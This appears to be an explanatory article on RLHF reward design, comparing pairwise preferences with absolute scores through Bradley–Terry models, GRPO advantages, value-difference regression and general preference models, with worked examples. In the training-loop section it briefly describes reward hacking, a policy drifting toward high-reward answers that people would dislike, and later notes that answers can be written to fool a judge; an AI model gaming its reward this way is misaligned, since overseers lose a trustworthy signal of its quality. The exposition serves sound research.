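# Combining Pairwise Preference and Absolute Reward Scores in RLHF

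## Rewards from comparisons and rewards from scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its own answers. People, or other language models standing in for them, judge a sample of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The language model, called the policy during training, then writes many new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to make answers with a high predicted reward more likely. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and RLHF is still a standard stage after a model's initial training on text.

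A judge can give each answer an *absolute score* (also called a "pointwise" score in the literature) or compare two answers and pick the better one, which is a *pairwise preference*. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and the policy writes four answers, A, B, C and D. A judge scoring each answer out of ten might give A an 8, B and C a 6, and D a 4. A judge comparing them two at a time might prefer A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D.

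Each record contains information that the other lacks. B and C have equal scores, but B ranks higher in the comparisons. If A were mediocre and the other three dreadful, the comparisons would be the same but the scores would change. Using both is therefore natural, and several recent training systems do. Combining them takes more than adding two numbers, because the rest of the training process changes the effect of each.

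Rewards from comparisons and rewards from scores are both older than chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions, as one of the first systems with an approach like modern RLHF. The main reference for the modern method is Christiano et al. (2017), in which people chose between clips of Atari play. Comparisons then became the default for language models, and scores now mostly appear as extra information attached to comparisons.

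### The training loop

The RLHF loop starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample answers from it and collect judgments of them. Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in this step. A rating form might run from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). A comparison form often records degrees of preference too, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but most developers discard the degrees before training and keep only which answer won.

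The usual reason for preferring comparisons is practical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that comparing answers is often easier and more reliable than scoring each one. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) add that experts may score similar answers inconsistently, which harms a model fitted to the absolute scores. One annotator may give an answer a 6 and another an 8, though both may agree that it is better than a second answer. Xiao and Zhu still consider ratings useful where data is abundant and consistent annotation is cheap. One drawback of comparisons is that they don't show whether the preferred answer is good, since an annotator comparing two wrong answers still picks one.

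Next, the developers train the reward model on the judgments. The policy then samples answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy in pursuit of this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

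Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and is zero when they are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change.

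The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment and was trained on a limited set of answers. Without some restraint, the policy can drift toward answers that earn a high reward but that no person would like. This is called reward hacking.

The classic algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It works with an *advantage*, $A$, a number that tells the update how strongly to make something more or less likely. PPO computes an advantage for every token (a word or piece of a word) with the help of a value model, a further network that predicts how much reward is still to come. If the outcome beats the prediction, the advantage is positive. PPO then maximises

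$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the answer, and the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20 percent. This keeps a single batch of answers from dragging the policy too far. As Xiao and Zhu count them, the whole arrangement takes four models: the policy, the frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model.

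### Turning judgments into rewards

A pairwise preference is a fact about two answers, and the objective above needs a number for one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, points out, was a tool for matching players in games long before anyone applied it to chatbots. It gives each competitor $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, let the competitors be two answers to the same prompt, and the formula becomes

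$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal rewards giving one half. To train the reward model, developers take pairs in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, and minimise

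$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that A wins is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if the annotator preferred B, in which case training pushes the two rewards toward the opposite order. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same losses, because the loss depends only on the difference. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt.

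In practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this design, with the Bradley–Terry loss, as the standard recipe. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the training as logistic regression on reward differences and does not claim that human values really are a single number. Sun goes further and argues that the Bradley–Terry form is unnecessary, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which an ordinary binary classifier can also learn to do.

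For ratings the bridge is shorter. If $\varphi(x,y)$ is the score that a person gave to answer $y$, the reward model can simply learn to predict it by minimising the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{point}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(x,y) - r(x,y))^2\big]$$

If the annotator scored answer A an 8, a prediction of 7 has a squared error of 1, and a prediction of 5 has a squared error of 9. The formula uses only one answer at a time, and a model that predicted three points too high on everything would be penalized on every answer.

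Projects that have ratings do not have to use this loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several that deliberately converted numerical scores into pairs. One trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on preferences derived from GPT-4's numerical ratings. Another did the same with values from a search over reasoning steps, and got better mathematical accuracy than by regressing on the values. In the 2017 Atari experiments, however, neither preference training nor regression was consistently better.

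### From rewards to an update

PPO's value model is expensive, since it is another large network that has to train alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without it. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its standing within that group. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes it out in full:

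$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \delta}, \qquad m = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1 - m)^2 + \dots + (r_G - m)^2}{G}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which goes into a clipped objective like PPO's.

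If the rewards for the four answers about the sky are their scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean reward is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. Answer A's normalized reward is $(8-6)/1.41 = 1.41$. The table also shows the results when the reward is the number of comparisons each answer won.

| Answer | Score | Advantage from scores | Comparisons won | Advantage from comparisons |
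|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.41 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 4 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |

Rewards from scores create no incentive for the policy to change how often it writes B or C, while rewards from comparisons make B more likely and C less likely. That change improves the policy if B is better but only adds noise if the judge was mostly guessing, and the win alone doesn't show which happened.

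Tied scores can stall training. If all four answers score 6, all four advantages are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a reward function which gives most of a group the same score drives that group's contribution toward zero, however many of the answers were wrong.

Lowering every score by four points, to 4, 2, 2 and 0, does not change the advantages in the table. GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes the absolute level of the scores, the information that comparisons lack. It also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gaps, so scores of 6.2, 6, 6 and 5.8 would produce the same advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division and so keeps the gaps. Lambert notes that dividing inflates the advantages for prompts on which the answers barely differ in reward, but that some of these are hard prompts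 on which only one or two answers succeed, and it may be worth learning a lot from them.

### What "pairwise" and "pointwise" refer to

The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" cause confusion because they can describe either the labels a reward model learns from (preferences or ratings) or the number of answers it judges at once. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes them by output: a pointwise model returns a score for one answer, and a pairwise model returns the better of two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) distinguishes them by the number of answers the judge sees. Lee and colleagues use the terms for training losses. All three uses are reasonable. Treating the type of label and the number of answers separately gives four cases.

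| | Reads one answer when judging | Reads two answers when judging |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns from preferences** | Standard Bradley–Terry reward model | Model that takes in both answers and predicts the winner |
| **Learns from ratings** | Regression on human scores | Judge that grades two answers side by side |

The standard reward model of RLHF sits in the top left corner. Its labels are comparisons, but the trained model takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number, as Xiao and Zhu state explicitly. RLHF therefore trains a policy on comparisons only in the sense that the reward model's labels are comparisons. The policy update itself uses scores, and it involves comparisons only when a method such as GRPO computes them from those scores.

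Generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a score, can also learn to score single answers from preferences. In *PaTaRM* (2025), the model writes several judgments of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, and it earns a reward when its scores agree with the known preference. The method needs no human ratings. *IRPM* (2026) also aims to avoid them, on the grounds that rating single answers costs more at scale than collecting preferences.

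*ReinDriveGen* (2026), a system that generates driving scenes, provides a clean comparison for the top right corner, though from outside language. Its reward comes from a model that takes in two images of vehicles and predicts which is better. As a check, its developers also trained a Bradley–Terry model that scores each image alone, on top of the same frozen image network. The two-image model predicted 95 percent of test preferences correctly and the one-image model 91 percent. The gain is real but modest, and it may not carry over to text.

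The bottom left corner holds plain rating regression and what Lambert calls outcome reward models, which learn from a right-or-wrong label on each solution to a problem and need no second solution. Ratings can also help train a judge that compares two answers. *VideoJudge* (2025), a project on judging answers about videos, produced about 104,000 rated answers and trained a single-answer judge on them. It then paired higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones and trained a second judge to pick the better of the two.

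The bottom right corner is the least familiar. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, with human ratings from 1 to 5 for how close each answer came to native quality. They then asked eight language models, without any special training, to grade the answers either one at a time or in pairs. The models graded each answer even when they saw two together, and the researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the grades. Agreement with the human result rose from 42 percent with single answers to 59 percent with pairs for GPT-4.1, and from 41 to 57 percent for the small model Qwen3-4B. The individual grades also got closer to the human ones. Adding three worked examples to the single-answer prompt did not close the gap. Part of the gain may come from the set-up, since the human annotators also saw both answers when they rated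 them. The researchers later trained judges of this kind on the ratings.

They call this format "pairwise", but *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the same arrangement "pointwise". Its judge, DeepSeek-GRM, can read two or more answers together and give each a score from 1 to 10.

Although reading two answers together helps, people still score answers alone, mainly because this takes fewer judgments. For a group of 16 answers, a single-answer judge makes 16 judgments. Comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge reads each pair in both orders, a usual precaution because judges tend to favour a position. Sorting the answers with fewer comparisons is risky because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also reports earlier findings that length and tone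 sway comparisons more easily than single scores, while single scores are more easily manipulated by answers written to fool the judge.

### Where the two signals can be combined

The loop offers three places to bring preferences and scores together: the reward model's training, the reward formula and the advantage.

A single reward model can learn from both kinds of label and still produce a single reward for the policy. This is the least disruptive option because the rest of the RLHF loop stays the same. Meta used a version of this for Llama 2. It trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the rewards of two answers when annotators had seen a larger gap in quality. Meta dropped the idea for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank.

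The developer can combine the two signals in the reward formula, before GRPO computes advantages, for instance by adding each answer's score to the share of comparisons it won. The four answers about the sky then get rewards of 9, 6.67, 6.33 and 4. Answer B's advantage is only +0.09 because the scores spread over four points and the shares over one. How much a signal affects the advantage depends on its spread within the group as well as its coefficient.

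To combine the signals in the advantage, the developer first normalises each one within the group. Averaging the two advantage columns in the table gives B an advantage of +0.22. The judgments and the equal weighting are unchanged, but B's advantage is now more than twice as large. Combining at this stage also lets a developer treat the signals unequally, for example by using comparisons only where the scores tie.

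## What a comparison leaves out and what a score adds

Information is *ordinal* if it gives only an order and *cardinal* if it also gives the sizes of the gaps. "A beats B" is ordinal, while "A scores 8 and B scores 6" is cardinal if a two-point gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale. A score also gives a level, so we know that 8 and 6 are both in the upper half of a ten-point scale. The gap and the level have different uses in training.

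Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that preference data has a basic flaw because it shows which response is better but not how much better. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second improves the wording on two others. Comparisons favour the second model by two wins to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording 0.2, the first model is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only ordinal data can always pick the best available model, however many comparisons it has, because very different values can produce the same wins.

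The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two answers from how often each wins. Winning 73 percent of the time means a lead of one unit, and 95 percent means a lead of about three. Whitfill and Slocum argue that these frequencies can badly misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements the same gap. They add that real datasets usually have only one comparison per pair of answers, which gives no frequency. This second problem seems less serious, since a reward model can pool similar pairs.

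Their alternative is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five annotators, who reported that naming a price took 6 to 10 percent longer than picking the better answer. A model trained on the prices predicted unseen prices with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on which answer was preferred. Some of that advantage is expected, because the first model was trained on the same kind of label used in the test.

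Prices of this kind are cardinal, but they measure only the difference in value between two answers. An annotator might pay five dollars to replace A with B, and both answers may still be terrible. A developer needs absolute scores to learn how good each answer is.

Gaps between scores can also be lost later, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A designer who collects cardinal data so that medical errors count more than wording also needs an update that preserves those gaps, such as Dr. GRPO.

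### Constants that comparisons cannot fix

The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can differ from prompt to prompt. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt and define a new reward $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The two rewards predict exactly the same preferences, so preference data cannot distinguish them. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call such rewards equivalent and point out that rewards for answers to different prompts are therefore not comparable. A reward model might give 3 to a wrong answer about physics and 1 to a perfect recipe, and a different choice of constants would reverse the order without changing any preference. For the same reason, scores from a reward model trained on comparisons don't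 show whether both answers to a prompt are bad. Developers sometimes set the average reward to zero, but this convention adds no information about quality.

In principle, the missing constant $c(x)$ doesn't change which policy is best, because it shifts the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ by the same amount. The absolute level of the reward matters for other decisions, such as whether an answer is good enough to show to a user or whether a prompt has any good answers. Some ratings could supply that level, which is one reason to train a reward model on both comparisons and ratings.

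The constant can still affect training, which is Wu and colleagues' complaint about PPO. In the simplest case, PPO's advantage is the reward minus the value model's prediction. If two answers have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 and the value model predicts 1, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so PPO raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. An equivalent reward model that adds 3 to every answer to this prompt gives rewards of 4.5 and 3.5. If the value model starts from the same place, it still predicts 1, so the advantages are +3.5 and +2.5, and PPO raises the probability of both answers. The problem should fade as the value model learns to predict higher rewards, but until then, two reward models with identical information about preferences produce different updates. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO has this defect whenever the value model starts from the same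 place with both reward models.

Their algorithm, P3O, samples two answers per prompt and updates the policy on the difference between the answers' rewards, so the per-prompt constant $c(x)$ cancels. In tests on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions, it reached a better trade-off than PPO between reward and distance from the initial policy. On the questions, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57 percent of comparisons. Unlike PPO, P3O also uses no value model and treats each answer as a whole instead of token by token, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the constants.

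GRPO removes them too, by subtracting the group's mean:

$$r_i - m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_i - r_j)$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's average lead over the answers in the group (counting a lead of zero over itself), so a constant added to every reward cancels out. In a group of two, the centred reward is half the difference between the two rewards, which is P3O's signal up to a factor of two. GRPO therefore compares answers even when its rewards are absolute scores. The level of a score can influence the policy only earlier, while the reward model is being trained.

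### Learning from scores or from their differences

Suppose that a developer has numerical scores for several answers to each prompt. The reward model could learn to predict the scores themselves or the differences between them. Lee and colleagues analyse this choice. They write the true reward as

$$r^{*}(x,y) = f^{*}(x,y) + b(x)$$

where $f^{*}$ is a part that the reward model can learn and $b$ is a nuisance that depends only on the prompt, such as how harsh a rater is on that subject. The reward model picks a function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates. The class contains $f^{*}$ but may contain nothing that can represent $b$.

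*Value regression* fits each score $r_j$ separately and minimises the average of

$$\big(f(x,y_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

*Value-difference regression* takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and minimises the average of

$$\Big(\big[f(x,y_j) - f(x,y_k)\big] - \big[r_j - r_k\big]\Big)^2$$

Both $r_j$ and $r_k$ contain the nuisance term $b(x)$, so it cancels in their difference. Computing the second loss does not require going through all the pairs, because the loss equals, up to a constant factor, the squared error after subtracting each prompt's average error. GRPO uses the same centring during policy training, whereas here it is applied earlier, when training the reward model.

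Lee and colleagues construct a case in which value regression fails completely. Their numbers would fit a rater who scores answers from 0 to 8 and is generous about cooking but severe about law. In both subjects, an answer with an example deserves one point more than an answer without one. Half the prompts are about cooking and half are about law, but most of the cooking answers lack an example and most of the law answers have one.

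| | Score on cooking prompts | Score on law prompts | Average score in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With an example** | 7 (a quarter of cooking answers) | 1 (three quarters of law answers) | 2.5 |
| **Without an example** | 6 (three quarters of cooking answers) | 0 (a quarter of law answers) | 4.5 |

The reward model is chosen from two candidates, and neither takes the subject into account. The correct candidate gives 1 to answers with an example and 0 to the rest. The other gives each group its average score, which is 2.5 with an example and 4.5 without. The correct candidate has a mean squared error of 18 against the raw scores, and the other has 6.75. Value regression therefore selects the other candidate and ranks answers without an example higher. The chance of selecting the correct candidate shrinks exponentially with the number of prompts. Choosing answers by the resulting reward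 then loses one point on every prompt.

Value-difference regression picks the correct candidate once the data includes one prompt with both kinds of answer. On that prompt, the answer with the example scores one point higher. The correct candidate predicts this difference, while the other predicts that this answer will score two points lower.

GRPO cannot repair the first model's mistake afterwards. Centring removes a constant, and here the learned reward has the answers in the wrong order.

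The failure depends on three conditions: the rater's harshness varies between prompts, the kind of answer is correlated with that harshness, and the reward model cannot represent it. The third is the most doubtful for language models, since a large reward model reads the prompt and could learn that law answers get low scores. It would have more trouble if the harshness depended on something the text doesn't reveal, such as which annotator rated the prompt. Lee and colleagues leave open how well their description of the reward fits real language-model data.

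### How the errors compare

When $\mathcal{F}$ is a finite list of candidates, Lee and colleagues bound each method's squared error, which they measure after subtracting each prompt's average so that only differences between answers count. Let $n$ be the number of prompts and $N$ the total number of scored answers. With probability at least $1-\eta$, and leaving out most numerical constants, the bounds are

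$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{M^2 + MR}{n} + \frac{v}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\eta}$$

$$\text{value-difference regression:}\quad \left(\frac{M^2}{n} + \frac{v + MR}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\eta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the candidate closest to the full reward, including the nuisance. $M$ is the largest absolute value that any candidate can predict, $R$ is the largest possible absolute score, $v$ bounds the variance of the noise in the scores, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates.

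The term $2\varepsilon$ does not shrink with more data. In the example of the harsh rater, $\varepsilon$ is 6.75 however many prompts the developer collects. Differencing removes this term because it cancels the nuisance that caused it.

The other change is to the divisor of $MR$, which is the number of prompts in the bound for value regression and the total number of answers in the bound for value-difference regression. With 800 prompts and eight answers to each, the divisor rises from 800 to 6,400. The larger divisor can matter a lot when raters' habits spread the scores over a much wider range than differences in quality do. Both bounds keep the term $M^2/n$, because extra answers to old prompts provide little information about new prompts.

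Differencing loses this clear advantage when $f$ is a weighted sum of features, as in a reward model that trains only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network. A nuisance still hurts only value regression. Without one, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds become

$$\text{value regression:}\quad \frac{v\,d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha^2 d}{N^2} \qquad\quad \text{value-difference regression:}\quad \frac{v\,d_c}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_c^2 d_c}{N^2}$$

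Here $d$ is the number of features, and $d_c$ is the number of independent directions in which answers to the same prompt differ. The quantity $\alpha$ measures how extreme a single answer's features can be relative to their usual spread, and $\alpha_c$ does the same for the difference between two answers.

Either $\alpha$ or $\alpha_c$ can be larger. In one toy example, there is a single prompt and a single feature, which equals 2 for 1 percent of the answers and 1 for the rest. Then $\alpha$ is about 2 and $\alpha_c$ is about 7, because almost every pair of answers has a difference of zero and only the rare exceptions are informative. In a second example, one feature is present on 1 percent of prompts, for every answer to them, and another varies evenly between answers. Then $\alpha$ is about 7 and $\alpha_c$ is about 1.4, because the rare feature cancels when two answers to the same prompt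 are compared. Comparing answers is therefore a poor way to learn when a policy nearly always answers a given prompt in the same style, but scores can still help if the style changes from one prompt to another.

These are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove which method does better in a particular case. Lee and colleagues ran experiments to test that.

### Experiments on the two losses

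The first experiment simulated 200 prompts with eight answers each. An answer's true quality depended on one feature with two possible values. The researchers varied the size of the nuisance and how often a prompt's less common value appeared. Each trained model then picked an answer to new prompts, and the researchers measured the regret, the reward lost by not picking the best answer. The table shows the results when the less common value made up 2 percent of answers.

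| Size of the nuisance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of value regression minus regret of value-difference regression | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |

Negative numbers favour fitting the scores directly. With no nuisance, that method won in all eight versions of the problem, but only narrowly. With a large nuisance, differencing won by a margin about sixty times as large. Fitting the scores won by a wide margin (0.84 with no nuisance) only when the less common value never appeared, so that no comparison within a prompt could measure its worth. Lee and colleagues also tried a weighted mix of the two losses, choosing the weight by testing on held-out prompts. The mix performed close to the better method everywhere except in that extreme case.

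In a test on real text, the small model Llama 3.2 3B wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models scored them. Linear models trained on 800 of the prompts, with between 2 and 512 scored answers per prompt, then had to pick the best of the 1,000 answers to each remaining prompt. With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, differencing had lower regret for all three reward models, and at 512 the reductions were 10, 13 and 24 percent. An automated judge can score 64 answers to every prompt, though few human annotators would.

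In a third experiment, reward models guided a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. Training on preferences derived from the scores led to 16 correct answers against 15 with one type of model, and 13 against 10 with another. Each result comes from a single search run, so these small differences are weak evidence.

All of these methods started from the same numerical scores. Value-difference regression needs the size of each difference, such as A scoring two points more than B, which an ordinary human comparison doesn't record. The analysis is a reason to consider training on differences when ratings are available, but it gives no reason to think that people compare better than they rate. $b(x)$ also cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, but Lee and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the trade-off applies there.

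### Preferences that no score can represent

A complete set of scores determines the winner of every comparison. Comparisons can contain information that scores cannot only when they form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward cannot represent a cycle, because if A's reward exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's must exceed C's. Absolute ratings have the same limit because they are also ordered numbers.

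Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed a reward model that can represent such patterns, the General Preference Model. In its simplest form it gives each answer two numbers, $u$ and $w$, instead of one. The preference score of answer $i$ over answer $j$ is

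$$q(y_i, y_j) = u_i w_j - w_i u_j$$

and the chance that $i$ wins is $\sigma(q)$. Swapping the answers flips the sign, and an answer scores zero against itself. If $w$ is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes $u_i - u_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with $u$ as the reward. If $w$ can vary, the answers can sit at different points on a circle. Place A, B and C a third of the way round from one another and each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which is a 70 percent chance of winning. The full model uses several such pairs of numbers, or dimensions, and adds up their scores. It has to process each answer only once, which avoids the cost of judging every pair.

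The researchers tested the new model on four datasets that they had built to contain cycles. In one, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat honesty. The new model predicted all the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50 and 63 percent. Any ranking of three answers contradicts at least one comparison in a cycle, so a model that gives each answer a single score can predict at most 67 percent correctly on data made up entirely of such cycles. The test confirms that the new model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how common they are in human judgments, because the researchers made the cycles themselves.

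The evidence from ordinary data is weaker. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. They also trained policies with each reward model and compared their answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. After three rounds, the policies trained with the new model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry rewards, but they also wrote longer answers. Their length-controlled win rates, which correct for judges' preference for long answers, were lower.

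### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of reward model in a loop like GRPO's. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, and the frozen reward model gives each answer its numbers in $k$ dimensions. In each dimension $\ell$, the algorithm averages an answer's preference scores against the rest of the group:

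$$\hat{q}_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} q_\ell(y_i, y_j)$$

It then normalises these averages within the group, one dimension at a time, and adds up the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \lambda_\ell\, \frac{\hat{q}_{i,\ell} - m_\ell}{s_\ell + \delta}$$

Here $m_\ell$, $s_\ell$ and $\delta$ are GRPO's mean, standard deviation and small constant. The weights $\lambda_\ell$ can depend on the prompt, but they are all 1 in the main experiments.

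With one dimension and a weight of 1, this is exactly GRPO with $\hat{q}_i$ as the reward. If $w$ is also fixed at 1, then $\hat{q}_i$ is the answer's Bradley–Terry reward minus the average reward of the other answers, and the advantages are the same as in ordinary GRPO.

How the algorithm treats a cycle depends on which answers are in the group. If the policy writes A, B and C once each, every answer beats one rival and loses to the other by the same amount, so all the averages are zero and the algorithm treats the cycle as a tie. If the policy writes B twice, A beats both copies of B and loses to C, while C beats A and loses to both copies of B. In one dimension, A's advantage is then +1.41, C's is −1.41, and each B gets zero. Each answer still enters the update as a single number, but that number depends on what else the policy tends to write, which no fixed score can express.

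The algorithm also has a controller that acts when the spread of the preference scores becomes concentrated in one dimension. The controller lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with groups of eight answers and three dimensions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893. It also did better on three other benchmarks, although on one of them, Arena-Hard, every method won about 1 percent of comparisons or less. The researchers also changed parts of the method one at a time.

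| Version | Length-controlled win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Full method, three dimensions | 56.5 |
| Six dimensions | 55.7 |
| Two dimensions | 51.9 |
| One dimension | 44.2 |
| Three dimensions, normalised together | 52.3 |
| Three dimensions, no controller | 52.8 |

The controller mattered more as training went on. After five passes through the data, the win rate was 56.5 percent with it and 47.8 percent without it. Normalising the dimensions together also made answers about 500 tokens longer, which fits the researchers' explanation that a dimension correlated with length had come to dominate the sum.

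None of these experiments tests whether cycles matter. A single dimension can represent a cycle, as the three answers on the circle show, but the single-dimension version beat GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward by only about two points. Most of the gain came from adding dimensions and normalising each one separately. Three ordinary scores for different qualities, such as accuracy, safety and style, might do about as well if a developer normalised each within the group before adding them, but Umer and colleagues did not include that comparison.

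## Scoring an answer against a reference answer

The simplest way to turn comparisons directly into rewards is to compare every answer to a prompt with the same reference answer, the *anchor*. This takes one comparison per answer instead of one per pair. The reward can be the answer's lead over the anchor in points, its chance of winning, or just whether it wins or loses. The anchor can be an old answer, an unusually good one or another answer from the current group.

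### Subtracting the anchor's score

An anchor doesn't require a judge that compares answers. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, used an ordinary reward model that scores one answer at a time. Before training, they sampled up to five baseline answers to each prompt from the initial policy and scored them. During training they subtracted the average baseline score from the score of each new answer:

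$$r_{\text{con}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,b_j)$$

The answers $b_1,\dots,b_k$ are the baselines. The contrastive reward is a new answer's score minus the baselines' average score, so it is positive only when the policy improves on its starting point. If a new answer scores 1.5 and the baselines average 2, the reward is −0.5. On a harder prompt where the baselines average 0, the same score gives a reward of +1.5.

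Subtracting the reference answer's score also cancels the per-prompt constant $c(x)$, which addresses Wu and colleagues' objection that PPO is sensitive to this constant. The subtraction would change nothing with GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean score.

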